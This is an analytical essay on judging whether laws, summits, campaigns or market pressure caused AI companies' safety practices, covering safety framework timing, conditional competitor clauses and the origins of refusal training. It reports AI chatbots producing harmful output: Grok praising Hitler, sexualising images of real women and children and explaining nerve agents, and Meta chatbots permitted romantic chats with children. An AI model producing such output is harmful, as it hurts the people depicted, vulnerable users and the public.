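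In the logistic model, the jump from 2 to 15 per cent corresponds to a coefficient of 2.16. The analyst could attribute it to a variable that is 0 before the summit and 1 afterwards. But if a new AI model that could help people make biological weapons came out in the same month, a variable for its release would have identical values, so the analyst could estimate only the sum of the two effects. The logistic model would fit equally well with all 2.16 assigned to the summit or all of it to the new AI model. Researchers call an event that affects everyone at once a common shock.

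To separate the effect of a summit from that of a leap in AI ability, the analyst needs firms that experienced one without the other. Adding firms that experienced both would not help. A summit should mainly affect firms that signed something there, while a leap in ability should affect any firm close to building a model with that ability, whether or not it signed.

The real series has a similar jump, which can be roughly estimated by counting all 20 eventual signatories from the start. Seventeen had no framework after Seoul. Two of these published one by the end of 2024, a hazard of about 2 per cent a month. Seven of the other 15 did so by the end of March 2025, or about 19 per cent a month. None of the remaining eight did so in the following nine months.

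The Paris deadline is the obvious explanation for the jump, but OpenAI also released its reasoning model o1 in December 2024, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the European Union was drafting its Code of Practice. The fall to zero favours the deadline, because models kept improving and the drafting continued after March. But the fall could also have happened because the most willing firms had already published, leaving those least inclined to publish in the risk set.

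DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed and have no framework, though they were building strong models, which suggests that the ability to build such models doesn't by itself lead a company to adopt one. But the three Chinese signatories didn't publish a framework either, so signing seems to have made no difference in China. The summit probably led several Western companies to publish frameworks sooner, but the dates can't show how much sooner.

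### Dates that mislead

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols, and the governor vetoed it a month later. A company that published its framework early in 2025 may have expected California to try again. If we date the effect of a later law from the day it was signed, that framework would wrongly count as evidence that no law was needed. Dating the effect from the first serious bill helps, but an earlier start date also takes in more events that could explain the framework.

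The date on a document may also differ from the date of the practice. A company can test its models for years before it publishes a policy, or publish one and put it into practice much later. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in an update to the *International AI Safety Report* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tightened safeguards on new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help with biological weapons. By then their frameworks were at least several months old, and Anthropic's was well over a year old. The update also cites a study which found that companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly, doing best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights from theft. Stelling and colleagues found that many frameworks are worded too vaguely for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its promises, and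 that some promises hold only under certain conditions.

Adoption dates also depend on what counts as adoption. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found safeguards for released models in all 12 policies, but only nine set thresholds for dangerous abilities and only eight said when the company would halt development. An analyst studying promises to halt should therefore count eight adoptions. Policies also change after they are adopted. According to METR's *Published company policies*, Anthropic had issued nine versions of its policy by 2026, from 1.0 to 3.4, so a firm that copied it in 2025 copied a different text from the one available in 2023.

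Influence is hardest to identify when firms all influence each other. The economist Charles Manski named this the reflection problem in 1993, because it resembles watching a person and their mirror image move together and trying to work out which is causing the movement. Suppose two similar firms each spend $20 million a year on safety testing. Each might spend that amount whatever the other does. Or each might spend $10 million plus half of what the other spends, which also comes to $20 million (10 + 0.5 × 20). The spending figures are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether the firms influence each other.

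An analyst can distinguish copying from independent choice if something affects only one firm. Suppose an investor makes the first firm spend $6 million more. If the firms are independent, they now spend $26 million and $20 million. If they copy each other, the first firm's increase raises the second's spending, which raises the first's again, until they settle at $28 million and $24 million. The second firm's extra $4 million is the evidence of copying. Knowing who moved first also helps, which is why Parinandi and colleagues used neighbours' laws from the previous year. It helps less with AI companies, which may learn of each other's plans before they are published.

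### Telling the routes apart

Each of Shipan and Volden's routes should leave different traces in the record of safety frameworks:

| Route | What the dates would show | What the documents would show |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Firms adopt after a rival's framework has visibly worked | Later versions keep what worked and drop what failed |
| Competition | Firms that sell to the same customers adopt close together | Firms avoid costly promises that their rivals have not made |
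| Imitation | Firms follow soon after the company they admire, then interest fades | Firms copy passages that do not suit their own products |
| Coercion | Firms adopt just before a deadline, and only if the rule covers them | Firms include what the rule requires and little else |

The cluster of frameworks around the Paris summit looks most like coercion, although the only penalty for breaking the promise was embarrassment. Cohere's framework is some evidence against pure imitation. METR found that most frameworks cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, as the early ones did. But Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, wrote instead about malware, insecure code and discriminatory results, which are closer to its customers' problems.

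American state laws allow a better test, because California and New York each passed two kinds of AI law in 2025, one on companion chatbots and one on frontier models. According to Brennen, 14 states passed laws on companion chatbots or something similar in the first half of 2026, and most of these laws built on the ones in California and New York. Republicans fully controlled eight of the 14 states and Democrats fully controlled six. In the same period, only Illinois passed a bill like the California and New York frontier laws, while Connecticut adopted only their whistleblower protections.

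Chatbot laws spread much faster than frontier model laws, so other states must have cared about the subject and not only about resembling California. Parents in every state worry about chatbots, while few states are home to a company that builds frontier models. The shared wording is good evidence that the states copied how to write the laws. It is weaker evidence that they would have passed none without California and New York, since they had their own reasons to act.

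Federal pressure is another possible explanation. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to challenge burdensome state AI laws in court and to consider withholding broadband money from states that passed them. The order spared child safety laws, a category that covers much of what the chatbot laws do. By July 2026, 29 states had passed an AI law that year, down from 39 at the same point in 2025.

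If the threat to broadband money deterred states from passing AI laws, the states with the most to lose should have been the least likely to pass them. States without a new AI law did stand to receive more on average, $921 million compared with $742 million. But much of that gap came from California, which Brennen expected to pass a law before the end of the year, and that would bring the two averages much closer. He saw no simple link between a state's party or funding and whether it had held back.

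## Can insiders say what their organization would have done anyway?

Whether a company would have adopted a safeguard anyway usually depends on what it had planned, which adoption dates don't show. Those plans are in budgets, drafts and roadmaps that outsiders don't see. OpenAI's product managers, for instance, know whether anyone had set a launch date for parental controls before the Raine family sued. They may also know who had argued against the controls and what changed that person's mind.

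An insider can know an organization's plans and still misjudge what would have happened without a particular actor. Christiano knew OpenAI's work on human feedback better than his critics did, but he was also defending himself when he estimated that the work had made little difference.

### Hindsight and loyalty

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiment on hindsight bias in 1975. His participants read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then rated how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know how the war ended put the probability of a British victory at about 34 per cent on average. Those told that the British had won put it at 57 per cent. He told other groups that the war had ended differently, and they too overrated the ending they had heard. Asking people to answer as if they did not know the outcome did little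 to reduce the bias.

An error of that size can change how much credit a campaign receives. In an invented case, a safeguard had a 95 per cent chance of appearing with a campaign and a 34 per cent chance without it, so the campaign contributed 61 percentage points. If hindsight raised the staff's estimate of the second figure to 57 per cent, the contribution would appear to be only 38 points.

Staff's memories of what they expected at the time also shift. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students forecast the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to Peking and Moscow, and later asked them to recall their forecasts. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

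Experts also protect their theories. In 1998, Philip Tetlock reported how specialists in world politics judged close calls, moments when history might easily have gone another way. They tended to reject close calls that threatened their preferred theory and to accept ones that excused their own failed forecasts. This tendency was strongest among specialists who liked simple, settled answers. An engineer who believes that customers drive safety work may therefore sincerely deny that a lawsuit came close to deciding whether a safeguard was built.

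Self-interest can bias a company's answer in either direction. A company that opposes a testing law gains by claiming that it would have tested its models anyway. When the same company wants credit for leading the industry, it gains by claiming that nobody would have tested models without it.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that by acting responsibly Anthropic can make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist. One way is through recruitment. When candidates join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

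thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may cite the practice to show they fit in, which would mislead the other companies about its importance. A false impression could still change what those companies do, however. The bigger difficulty is that Amodei is an outsider at the companies he believes he influenced. Their recruiters and budget holders would be better witnesses.

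### Would you have bought it without the rebate?

Evaluators of energy-efficiency subsidies have the most practice at asking such questions. An electricity company pays part of the cost of an efficient boiler or refrigerator, and a regulator wants to know how much energy the payments saved. Some buyers, known as free riders, would have chosen the same model without the subsidy.

Evaluators usually find them by survey. They ask whether the buyer would otherwise have bought the same model, a less efficient one or nothing, and whether the purchase would have come later. They may also ask whether the buyer had picked the model before hearing about the subsidy. The answers give a free-rider share, F. Evaluators then add O, for efficient purchases that people made because of the programme without claiming its money. This is spillover again, but here it adds to the programme's credit:

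net effect = gross effect × (1 − F + O)

Suppose 1,000 households buy subsidised boilers, and each saves 2 megawatt-hours a year compared with a standard boiler. The gross saving is 2,000 megawatt-hours a year. In the survey, 30 per cent said they would have bought the same boiler anyway, 40 per cent a boiler of intermediate efficiency, and 30 per cent the standard one. If the evaluator counts each buyer in the middle group as half a free rider, the free-rider rate F is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. With spillover of 0.1, the net saving is 2,000 × (1 − 0.5 + 0.1) = 1,200 megawatt-hours a year.

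Counting each in-between buyer as a quarter of a free rider would raise the result to 1,400, and counting each as three-quarters would lower it to 1,000. The result therefore depends heavily on the evaluator's scoring rule, even if every household answers truthfully.

Other methods avoid asking people what they would have done. The economists Judson Boomhower and Lucas Davis studied a Mexican programme that subsidised replacements for old refrigerators and air conditioners. The subsidy depended on a household's past electricity use. In 2014 they compared households just above and below the cut-offs and concluded that about half of the participants would have bought the efficient appliance without a subsidy.

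Jeffrey Smith, Alexander Whalley and Nathaniel Wilcox tested participants' own judgements more directly, using an American job-training programme that had admitted applicants at random. This let them estimate how much the training helped different kinds of people, which they compared with participants' answers about whether it had helped. They found little relationship between the two, and the answers were more closely related to how well people were doing afterwards. By analogy, staff may credit a law or campaign with a safeguard because the safeguard turned out well.

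A subsidy survey covers hundreds or thousands of buyers, so some of their individual errors cancel out. This is less likely when the question is about one decision at an AI company, because the few people who know how it was made mostly share the same employer and interests.

### Questions for an AI company

Suppose a company lets outsiders test its models after a state passes a law requiring it, and an interviewer wants to know whether it would have done so anyway. "Would you have done it without the law?" is too vague. The interviewer should describe the alternative, for example that the governor vetoed the bill and no other state revived it, and define the safeguard, for example as outside testers getting access at least two weeks before release.

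The interviewer should then ask for probabilities at several dates, separately from questions about how thorough the testing would have been. Suppose an employee gives a 20 per cent chance that testing would have begun within one year without the law, 50 per cent within two and 80 per cent within three. If the chance rises steadily between those dates, the average chance that testing has not yet begun is 0.9 in the first year, 0.65 in the second and 0.35 in the third, so the expected time without testing over the three years is 1.9 years. If the law brought in testing immediately, its acceleration credit up to the three-year cut-off is also 1.9 years.

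Each person should answer privately, before hearing what colleagues or managers think. The wording of the question matters too. When Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow asked experts to consider detailed ways the Cuban missile crisis could have ended worse, the experts rated a worse ending as more likely. An interviewer could ask half the staff to start with ways the testing might have happened without the law, and the other half to start with ways it might not have, then compare the two groups' estimates.

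Interviewing people with opposed interests is more informative than interviewing a larger number of people who agree. Suppose the company's lobbyist, who fought the law requiring testing, has a 95 per cent chance of saying that testing was coming anyway if that is true, and an 80 per cent chance of saying so if it is false. Starting from even odds, this claim raises the probability that testing was coming anyway to only 54 per cent. But if the lobbyist admits that the company would not have tested without the law, the odds that the law was needed become 0.20 to 0.05, which is a probability of 80 per cent.

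An Anthropic employee who led the 2026 rewrite of the company's safety policy believes that, without something like the policy, the company would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks about chemical and biological weapons. The employee gives a specific reason: the work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and the policy gave them a shared goal. The employee also concedes that the policy's effect on security was mixed, which makes the account more credible. But the employee is still judging a policy they worked on. The engineers and sales staff who bore the burden could say whether they would have done the work without the policy.

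Budget lines, job advertisements and contracts from before the law are better evidence of a company's plans than insiders' recollections. But if the company finishes 60 per cent of comparable plans on time, the chance that it would have carried out a plan for outside testing on time without the law is about 60 per cent, unless that plan was unusually firm.

The best time to ask insiders is before the decision. Staff could write two sealed forecasts of the chance of testing by a fixed date, one assuming the law passes and one assuming it fails. Only one can be checked, but someone whose checked forecasts are usually accurate deserves more trust on the other.

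Companies sometimes publish what they plan to do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves a goal from 19 February 2026, which was to find jailbreaks internally at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find flaws. The company had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by 1 January 2027, and it reported finishing on 6 October, almost three months early. If a law requiring such testing had passed that November, the record would show that the law was not the cause. It would not show what led Anthropic to set the goal, and "moderate confidence" is too vague to score for accuracy.

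### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies have written down what they might do if their competitors behaved differently. Because the companies state these counterfactuals in advance, hindsight cannot distort them.

In the 2025 GovAI paper *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues examined 13 safety frameworks. At least six, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred explicitly or implicitly to risk compared with competitors' models.

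OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, is among the most detailed. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company was revising the framework by August 2026, so the clause is evidence of its position in 2025.

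Under the but-for test in Meta's framework, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Two models that could each enable the same attack might therefore both stay below the threshold. Williams and colleagues compare this to five asbestos mine operators who each deny blame for a worker's cancer because the other four would have caused it anyway. As with the merging fires in Minnesota, some courts would hold all five liable.

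Anthropic has changed its clause several times. In 2023 it could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), rewritten that February, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

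| Situation | Anthropic's policy in 2025 | Anthropic's policy from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | Pause if required safeguards are not ready | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, while the lead lasts |
| All relevant competitors have strong safeguards | Pause if required safeguards are not ready | Match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
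| A competitor has weak safeguards | May lower its own, but must acknowledge the risk and press the US government to act | No promise to delay, but keeps its existing protections |

The first two promises in the new policy cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of past AI progress into one.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that Anthropic's earlier commitments were already conditional in principle. The larger change is in the default. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. For future models, it now starts with weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones if competitors match them or if it has a clear lead.

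The default matters because companies can rarely verify what their competitors do. Williams and colleagues note that a company may not know a competitor's capabilities or the safeguards it applied before release. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50 per cent chance that competitors have strong safeguards and a 40 per cent chance that Anthropic can establish whether they do. If Anthropic acts only on what it can establish, and has no clear lead, the old default lets it lower its safeguards 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 per cent of the time, so it keeps strong ones at least 80 per cent of the time. Under the new default, it has to adopt strong ones only 20 per cent of the time.

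Insiders also disagreed about how firmly the old policy committed the company. One outside critic recalls more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees described it as binding the company to a mast. The employee who led the rewrite says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. The 2026 policy describes the previous one as applying regardless of what competitors did, although the 2025 text let Anthropic lower its safeguards in response to competitors. An analyst should therefore read the old documents as well as the company's later account of them.

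### What a clause reveals about dependence

The dependence of a company's safeguard on its competitors can be written as

d = P(company keeps it | competitors keep theirs) − P(company keeps it | competitors drop theirs)

Clauses like OpenAI's imply that d could be above zero. If it is, whoever persuaded one company to adopt a safeguard may deserve credit for other companies keeping it, and without one careful company, the others might have had weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues worry that a single defector could lead many companies to lower their safeguards.

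The clauses don't show how large d is. They mostly give permission, with words such as "might" and "could", and companies may write them to warn competitors or protect themselves legally. They also don't show what everyone would end up doing. If two companies each keep strong safeguards only when the other does, their rules allow both to keep them or both to drop them. A government that required both to keep them could make a large difference, even though each company could truthfully say it was willing to keep them if the other did.

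The reasons insiders give are also limited evidence. PC Gamer quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had expressed similar concerns. Their agreement is some evidence that competition affects both companies, but both also benefit from an explanation that puts the responsibility on others.

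Penalties can also distort what a company admits. Williams and Freund note that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. An interviewer who asked Anthropic's staff how dangerous a model was would have faced the same problem.

### Slowing down in autumn 2026

Events later in 2026 allow a limited check on these clauses. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The company also said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. So OpenAI did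 not wait for its competitors, but it had strengthened its safeguards after a July breach involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Its own failures therefore probably mattered more than its competitors' did.

In November, Anthropic delayed training its next AI model by six weeks. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company was also moving well over 100 people towards security, alignment and monitoring, and might extend the delay in January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also postponed the general release of new advanced models. Amodei called the training delay proactive and said no security incident had caused it.

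The promises in the February policy probably did not require this. Amodei described fierce competition, which doesn't suggest a clear lead, and strong evidence that every relevant competitor was safe would have been hard to get. In April, Anthropic added the possibility of pausing in other cases too, and called the change mostly a clarification. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, says the company would strongly consider pausing in such cases. Anyone who read the February promises as a forecast would have expected less caution than Anthropic showed.

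But OpenAI had paused two months earlier, so the delay does not show that Anthropic would slow down if its competitors did not. The delay also lasted only six weeks, whereas the employee who led the rewrite thought the old policy might have required a much longer pause, potentially of years. Anthropic's training schedule from before OpenAI's pause would help show whether the delay was already planned.

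## Would refusal training have come from commercial pressure alone?

People who think safeguards would have emerged anyway usually mean those that pay for themselves. Refusal training is their best example, because a chatbot that praises Hitler embarrasses the company selling it. Anthropic's six-week delay, by contrast, cost it money.

A precise version of the claim is that fear of scandal and demand from business customers would have led the leading developers to train their models to refuse harmful requests by the end of 2024. It assumes a world in which nobody who worried about the dangers of AI had worked for or advised an AI company, and no regulator had taken an interest in chatbots, though people could still sue companies under ordinary law.

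The claim that commercial pressure alone would have produced refusal training is easier to defend if a filter outside the model counts as a refusal and "harmful" mostly means offensive, and hardest to defend for refusals that hold up against a determined person who wants to build a weapon.

### What companies changed after a scandal

Microsoft launched a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and took it down within a day, after users got it to post racist and sexist remarks. Its successor, Zo, appeared nine months later. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism*, Zo would not discuss Brexit or Black Lives Matter, and when someone asked whether Donald Trump was racist, it replied that "that kinda language is just not a good look". Fortune (2016) interpreted these refusals as a precaution against repeating the Tay incident.

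Zo is the cleanest evidence for the claim because in 2016 hardly any AI safety researchers worked on chatbots, and no Western regulator was pressing Microsoft about them. China is a possible exception, since *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics* (Lui, 2016) shows that Microsoft already had experience filtering a chatbot in a censored market. But Microsoft blocked subjects rather than harmful requests, and the blocks did not always work. More than a year after Tay, reporters got Zo to call the Qur'an "very violent", although Microsoft had programmed it to avoid religion (Shah, *Microsoft's 'Zo' Chatbot Picked Up Some Offensive Habits*).

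Facebook's researchers came closer to refusal training in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), though they mainly targeted offensive language. They used a classifier, a program that sorts text into safe and unsafe, to check both the user's message and the chatbot's reply. If either was unsafe, the chatbot gave a stock answer or changed the subject. They also trained a model to give such answers without the classifier. The paper appeared 14 months before Anthropic's first paper on harmless assistants, so the technique did not depend on Anthropic.

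Meta's Galactica, a language model for scientists, is weaker evidence than it looks. Meta launched a public demo in November 2022 and withdrew it three days later, after critics objected to its plausible falsehoods and some offensive output. The Conversation pointed out that anyone could still get the code. Three months later, Meta released its next model, Llama, only to people who filled in a form. According to VentureBeat (2023), Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed this restriction on the reaction to Galactica. Someone leaked Llama a week after its release.

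Meta responded to the Galactica scandal by limiting access. It added extensive refusal training to the chat version of Llama 2 in July 2023, eight months after Galactica, but ChatGPT had been refusing requests in public for most of that time. Refusals would not have fixed Galactica's main fault anyway, because a model can invent a citation in reply to a harmless question.

### What business customers wanted

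OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020 and controlled it through usage rules, reviews of customers' plans and limits on volume. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company caught hundreds of people misusing the model, often in ways it had not expected to be common, such as advertising dubious medical products or acting out racist fantasies. It had capped the length of answers to limit disinformation, but found that the cap had little effect on violations.

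In June 2022, Cohere and AI21 Labs, two firms that sold language models to businesses, joined OpenAI in issuing recommendations for deploying them. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) lists content filters, approval of applications before launch, and learning from human feedback to reduce unsafe behaviour. Google and Microsoft welcomed the recommendations. Cohere and AI21 were not founded out of concern about AI catastrophe, so their support suggests that ordinary vendors saw a business reason for such measures, although they may just have followed OpenAI.

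App stores and cloud providers also put pressure on developers. Apple already required apps that carry users' posts to filter objectionable material. In March 2023 it delayed an update to BlueMail, an email app with a new AI writing tool, and asked the maker to add a filter or restrict the app to users aged 17 and over. Microsoft's cloud service filters OpenAI's models by default, and Microsoft promises to defend customers against copyright claims over AI output only if they keep certain protections switched on.

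These rules reflect what worried the businesses. Microsoft's main filters covered hate, sexual material, violence and self-harm. OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022) describes a free classifier for developers that covered the same four subjects. Neither had a separate category for instructions on making weapons.

OpenAI also reported that developers "overwhelmingly" preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback, and that customers liked models that were less likely to produce harmful or incorrect output. This is the best evidence of commercial demand for safety, but it is poor evidence of demand for refusals. OpenAI acknowledged in its InstructGPT paper that the model usually followed instructions even when the result could cause harm, and that it was more toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be. Customers preferred a model that did as they asked and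 was less likely to produce bad output by accident, whereas a refusal disappoints the user who made the request.

After OpenAI found players of the text game AI Dungeon using its model to generate sexual stories about children, the game's maker, Latitude, added a filter in April 2021. Many players complained that the filter blocked innocent stories and intruded on their privacy. In this case OpenAI pushed a safeguard onto Latitude, its customer, whereas the commercial argument predicts that customers will demand safeguards from their suppliers.

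### Who wrote the first papers

OpenAI said it built InstructGPT to make progress on long-term alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and that its original motivation was not commercial. The company had something to gain from saying so, but Christiano and a critic of his work on human feedback at OpenAI agree that he began that work before there was much money in it, which suggests the same.

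Anthropic's researchers had similar aims. Their 2021 paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, proposed that an AI assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and noted that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when a user wants help with something harmful. Their 2022 paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, raised the concern that the training might align a model only "on the surface" and leave harmful tendencies to appear in subtler situations. A company concerned only with its image would have less reason to worry about that.

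Doing the work first is not enough to pass the but-for test. Facebook's paper is evidence that others were working on refusals for offensive requests. Anthropic's distinctive contribution was to treat a refusal as a judgement about harm to other people, covering dangerous help as well as rude replies. A vendor might have reached the same idea after its first lawsuit over bomb-making instructions, but there is no example of one doing so before 2021.

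### Mistral and Grok

Two well-known firms that came later did not adopt strong refusals on their own, even though the technique was public by then. This suggests that commercial pressure alone was not enough.

The French company Mistral released its first model in September 2023 and announced that the chat version had no moderation mechanism. Researchers soon got it to answer questions that other chatbots refused. Within weeks Mistral published an optional instruction that made the model decline harmful requests, and in November 2024 it began selling a separate moderation tool. The initial lack of moderation did not deter investors, who valued the company at about $2 billion three months after the first release. Businesses that build on Mistral's models seem to want control over what a product refuses, which they get from a filter but not from trained refusals.

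xAI went further and used the lack of refusals as a selling point. When it introduced Grok in November 2023, it promised answers to "spicy" questions that most other AI systems rejected. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler on X, the social network, after xAI had told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The company deleted posts, removed the instruction and apologised, but it launched its next model, Grok 4, the day after the posts. Within a week the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Neither the scandal nor a large institutional customer forced xAI to become cautious.

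The image scandal of early 2026 allows a closer look at what moves such a company:

- **Late December 2025.** X lets users edit any picture on the site with Grok. Users start asking it to undress women, and some pictures show children.
- **2 January 2026.** As the outcry spreads, Grok's account admits lapses in its safeguards. India gives X 72 hours to act, and French ministers report the images to prosecutors.
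- **5 January.** Ofcom, the British communications regulator, says it has contacted X urgently.
- **9 January.** X limits Grok's image tools on the site to paying subscribers.
- **10 and 11 January.** Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok.
- **12 January.** Ofcom opens a formal investigation.
- **14 January.** California's attorney general opens an investigation. X says Grok will no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes, and that it will block the creation of such images in places where they are illegal.
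- **26 January.** The European Commission opens its own investigation.

Public anger and official action began at almost the same time, so the timing does not clearly show which led to the restrictions. But the first restriction came only after three governments became involved, and anyone who paid could still use the tool. The stricter restriction followed two national bans and a formal investigation. X tied part of it to local law, so the law probably shaped that part. Reporters who tested Grok in early February still obtained sexualised pictures.

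Commercial pressure was weak throughout. xAI announced $20 billion of new investment on 6 January, during the scandal. American senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Neither did, though either may have pressed xAI privately.

However, Grok's appeal depended partly on its rivals refusing questions that it would answer, so in a world without refusal training xAI might have had less to gain from shocking people. xAI is also atypical because its owner controls the social network where Grok's worst answers appeared, and advertisers had already left that network in large numbers.

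More cautious companies failed too. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Fear of scandal led Meta to remove the passages quickly once Reuters asked about them, but it had not stopped the company from approving them.

### Refusals that nobody notices

A company's expected loss from one kind of bad answer is roughly

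loss = incidents per year × chance the company gets the blame × cost when it does

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 grossly offensive answers a year, one in 100 becomes a news story, and each story costs the company $2 million in lost business. The company's expected loss is 1,000 × 0.01 × $2 million = $20 million a year. Now suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that the chatbot helps someone carry out a biological attack, a 10 per cent chance that investigators trace the help to the company, and a cost to the company of $10 billion if they do. The company's expected loss from an attack is only $1 million a year. If the attack did $1 trillion of damage, the expected loss to everyone would be $1 billion a year. These figures are invented, but the company's expected loss would be smaller than everyone's in reality too, because such an attack is hard to trace and a company cannot lose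 more than it is worth.

Money is not the only motive, since executives do not want to help kill people whether or not a safety movement exists. But they can act on that motive only if they know their model could help, and an ordinary user cannot tell a working recipe for a pathogen from nonsense. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it asked outside specialists to look for dangerous answers, and it trained the released version to refuse requests that an earlier version had answered. Tests like CAISI's of DeepSeek's models can also expose a hidden weakness and embarrass the company. In those cases, brand risk pushes companies to act only because someone else has done the testing, and many of the testers belong to the safety movement that the claim assumes is absent.

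Companies also treat the two kinds of refusal differently. They adjust refusals of offensive material to suit the market. Microsoft lets business customers change how strict its filters are, and in October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive announced plans to allow erotica for verified adults. Customers normally cannot loosen refusals about biological weapons, though some vetted researchers can. These refusals can also be expensive to enforce. An early research version of the classifiers Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks added about 24 per cent to the computing needed to run its model. No customer is known to have asked for these classifiers, and the Anthropic employee who led the 2026 rewrite of its safety policy credits the policy with getting such work done.

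xAI is an odd exception that supports the same conclusion. In August 2025, a month after the Hitler posts, it described filters on Grok 4 for requests about biological and chemical weapons. A company that cared little about embarrassment was guarding against the less visible danger. Its safety adviser was Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, and xAI had signed the Seoul commitments. Critics had also reported in July that Grok 4 would explain how to make nerve agents, so bad publicity may have contributed.

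### What two economic models predict

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer that supplies a language model to several competing firms. These could be travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice. Only the agencies pay for such accidents. An agency's cost per unit of output is

cost = a + b / Nᵝ

where N is the amount of safety training behind its product, a is the cost with perfect training, b is how much poor safety costs the agency, and β is how easily training fixes the problem. The developer moves first, and its training helps every agency. Each agency then adds more until

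N = (βbA / λ)^(1/(1+β))

unless the developer has already gone past that point. A measures how strongly an agency's profit depends on its costs, and λ is the price of a training example.

Competition leads agencies to invest more in safety than would be best for the industry's total profit, because a safer agency takes business from its rivals. But competition also lowers profits, which can leave agencies with less reason to invest overall. The developer may invest too little, because it pays for all its training and recovers only part of the benefit through fees. If it serves enough agencies, however, it can do so much training that the agencies add none of their own.

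Here b is the brand risk. Suppose β = 1 and A/λ = 100, and the developer does no extra training, so N starts at 1. For an embarrassing fault with b = 4, the agencies raise N to 20. For a fault that barely harms their brands, with b = 0.01, the formula gives N = 1, so they do nothing. The second case resembles help with a weapon, but applying the model there is a stretch because Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks.

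Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, ask what happens when a government sets a minimum level of safety. A general developer builds a model, a specialist adapts it, and they share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. In their simplest example revenue equals the final safety level, and each side pays the square of the safety it adds. With an equal split, the results are:

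| Rule | Safety from developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the developer contributes because the specialist would otherwise stop at 0.25 and both would earn less. With a minimum of 0.49 for the specialist alone, the developer can contribute nothing and let the specialist pay for everything. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, by up to a quarter. Rules for both raise safety and profits, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

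Tsoy finds no such backfiring. In Tsoy's model, a minimum below what the agencies would have reached anyway changes nothing. Tsoy attributes the difference partly to Laufer and colleagues using simpler costs and leaving out competition between specialists. A weak rule aimed only at the firms using a model could have a negative effect, so an analyst assigning credit should not assume that removing regulators always makes the baseline less safe.

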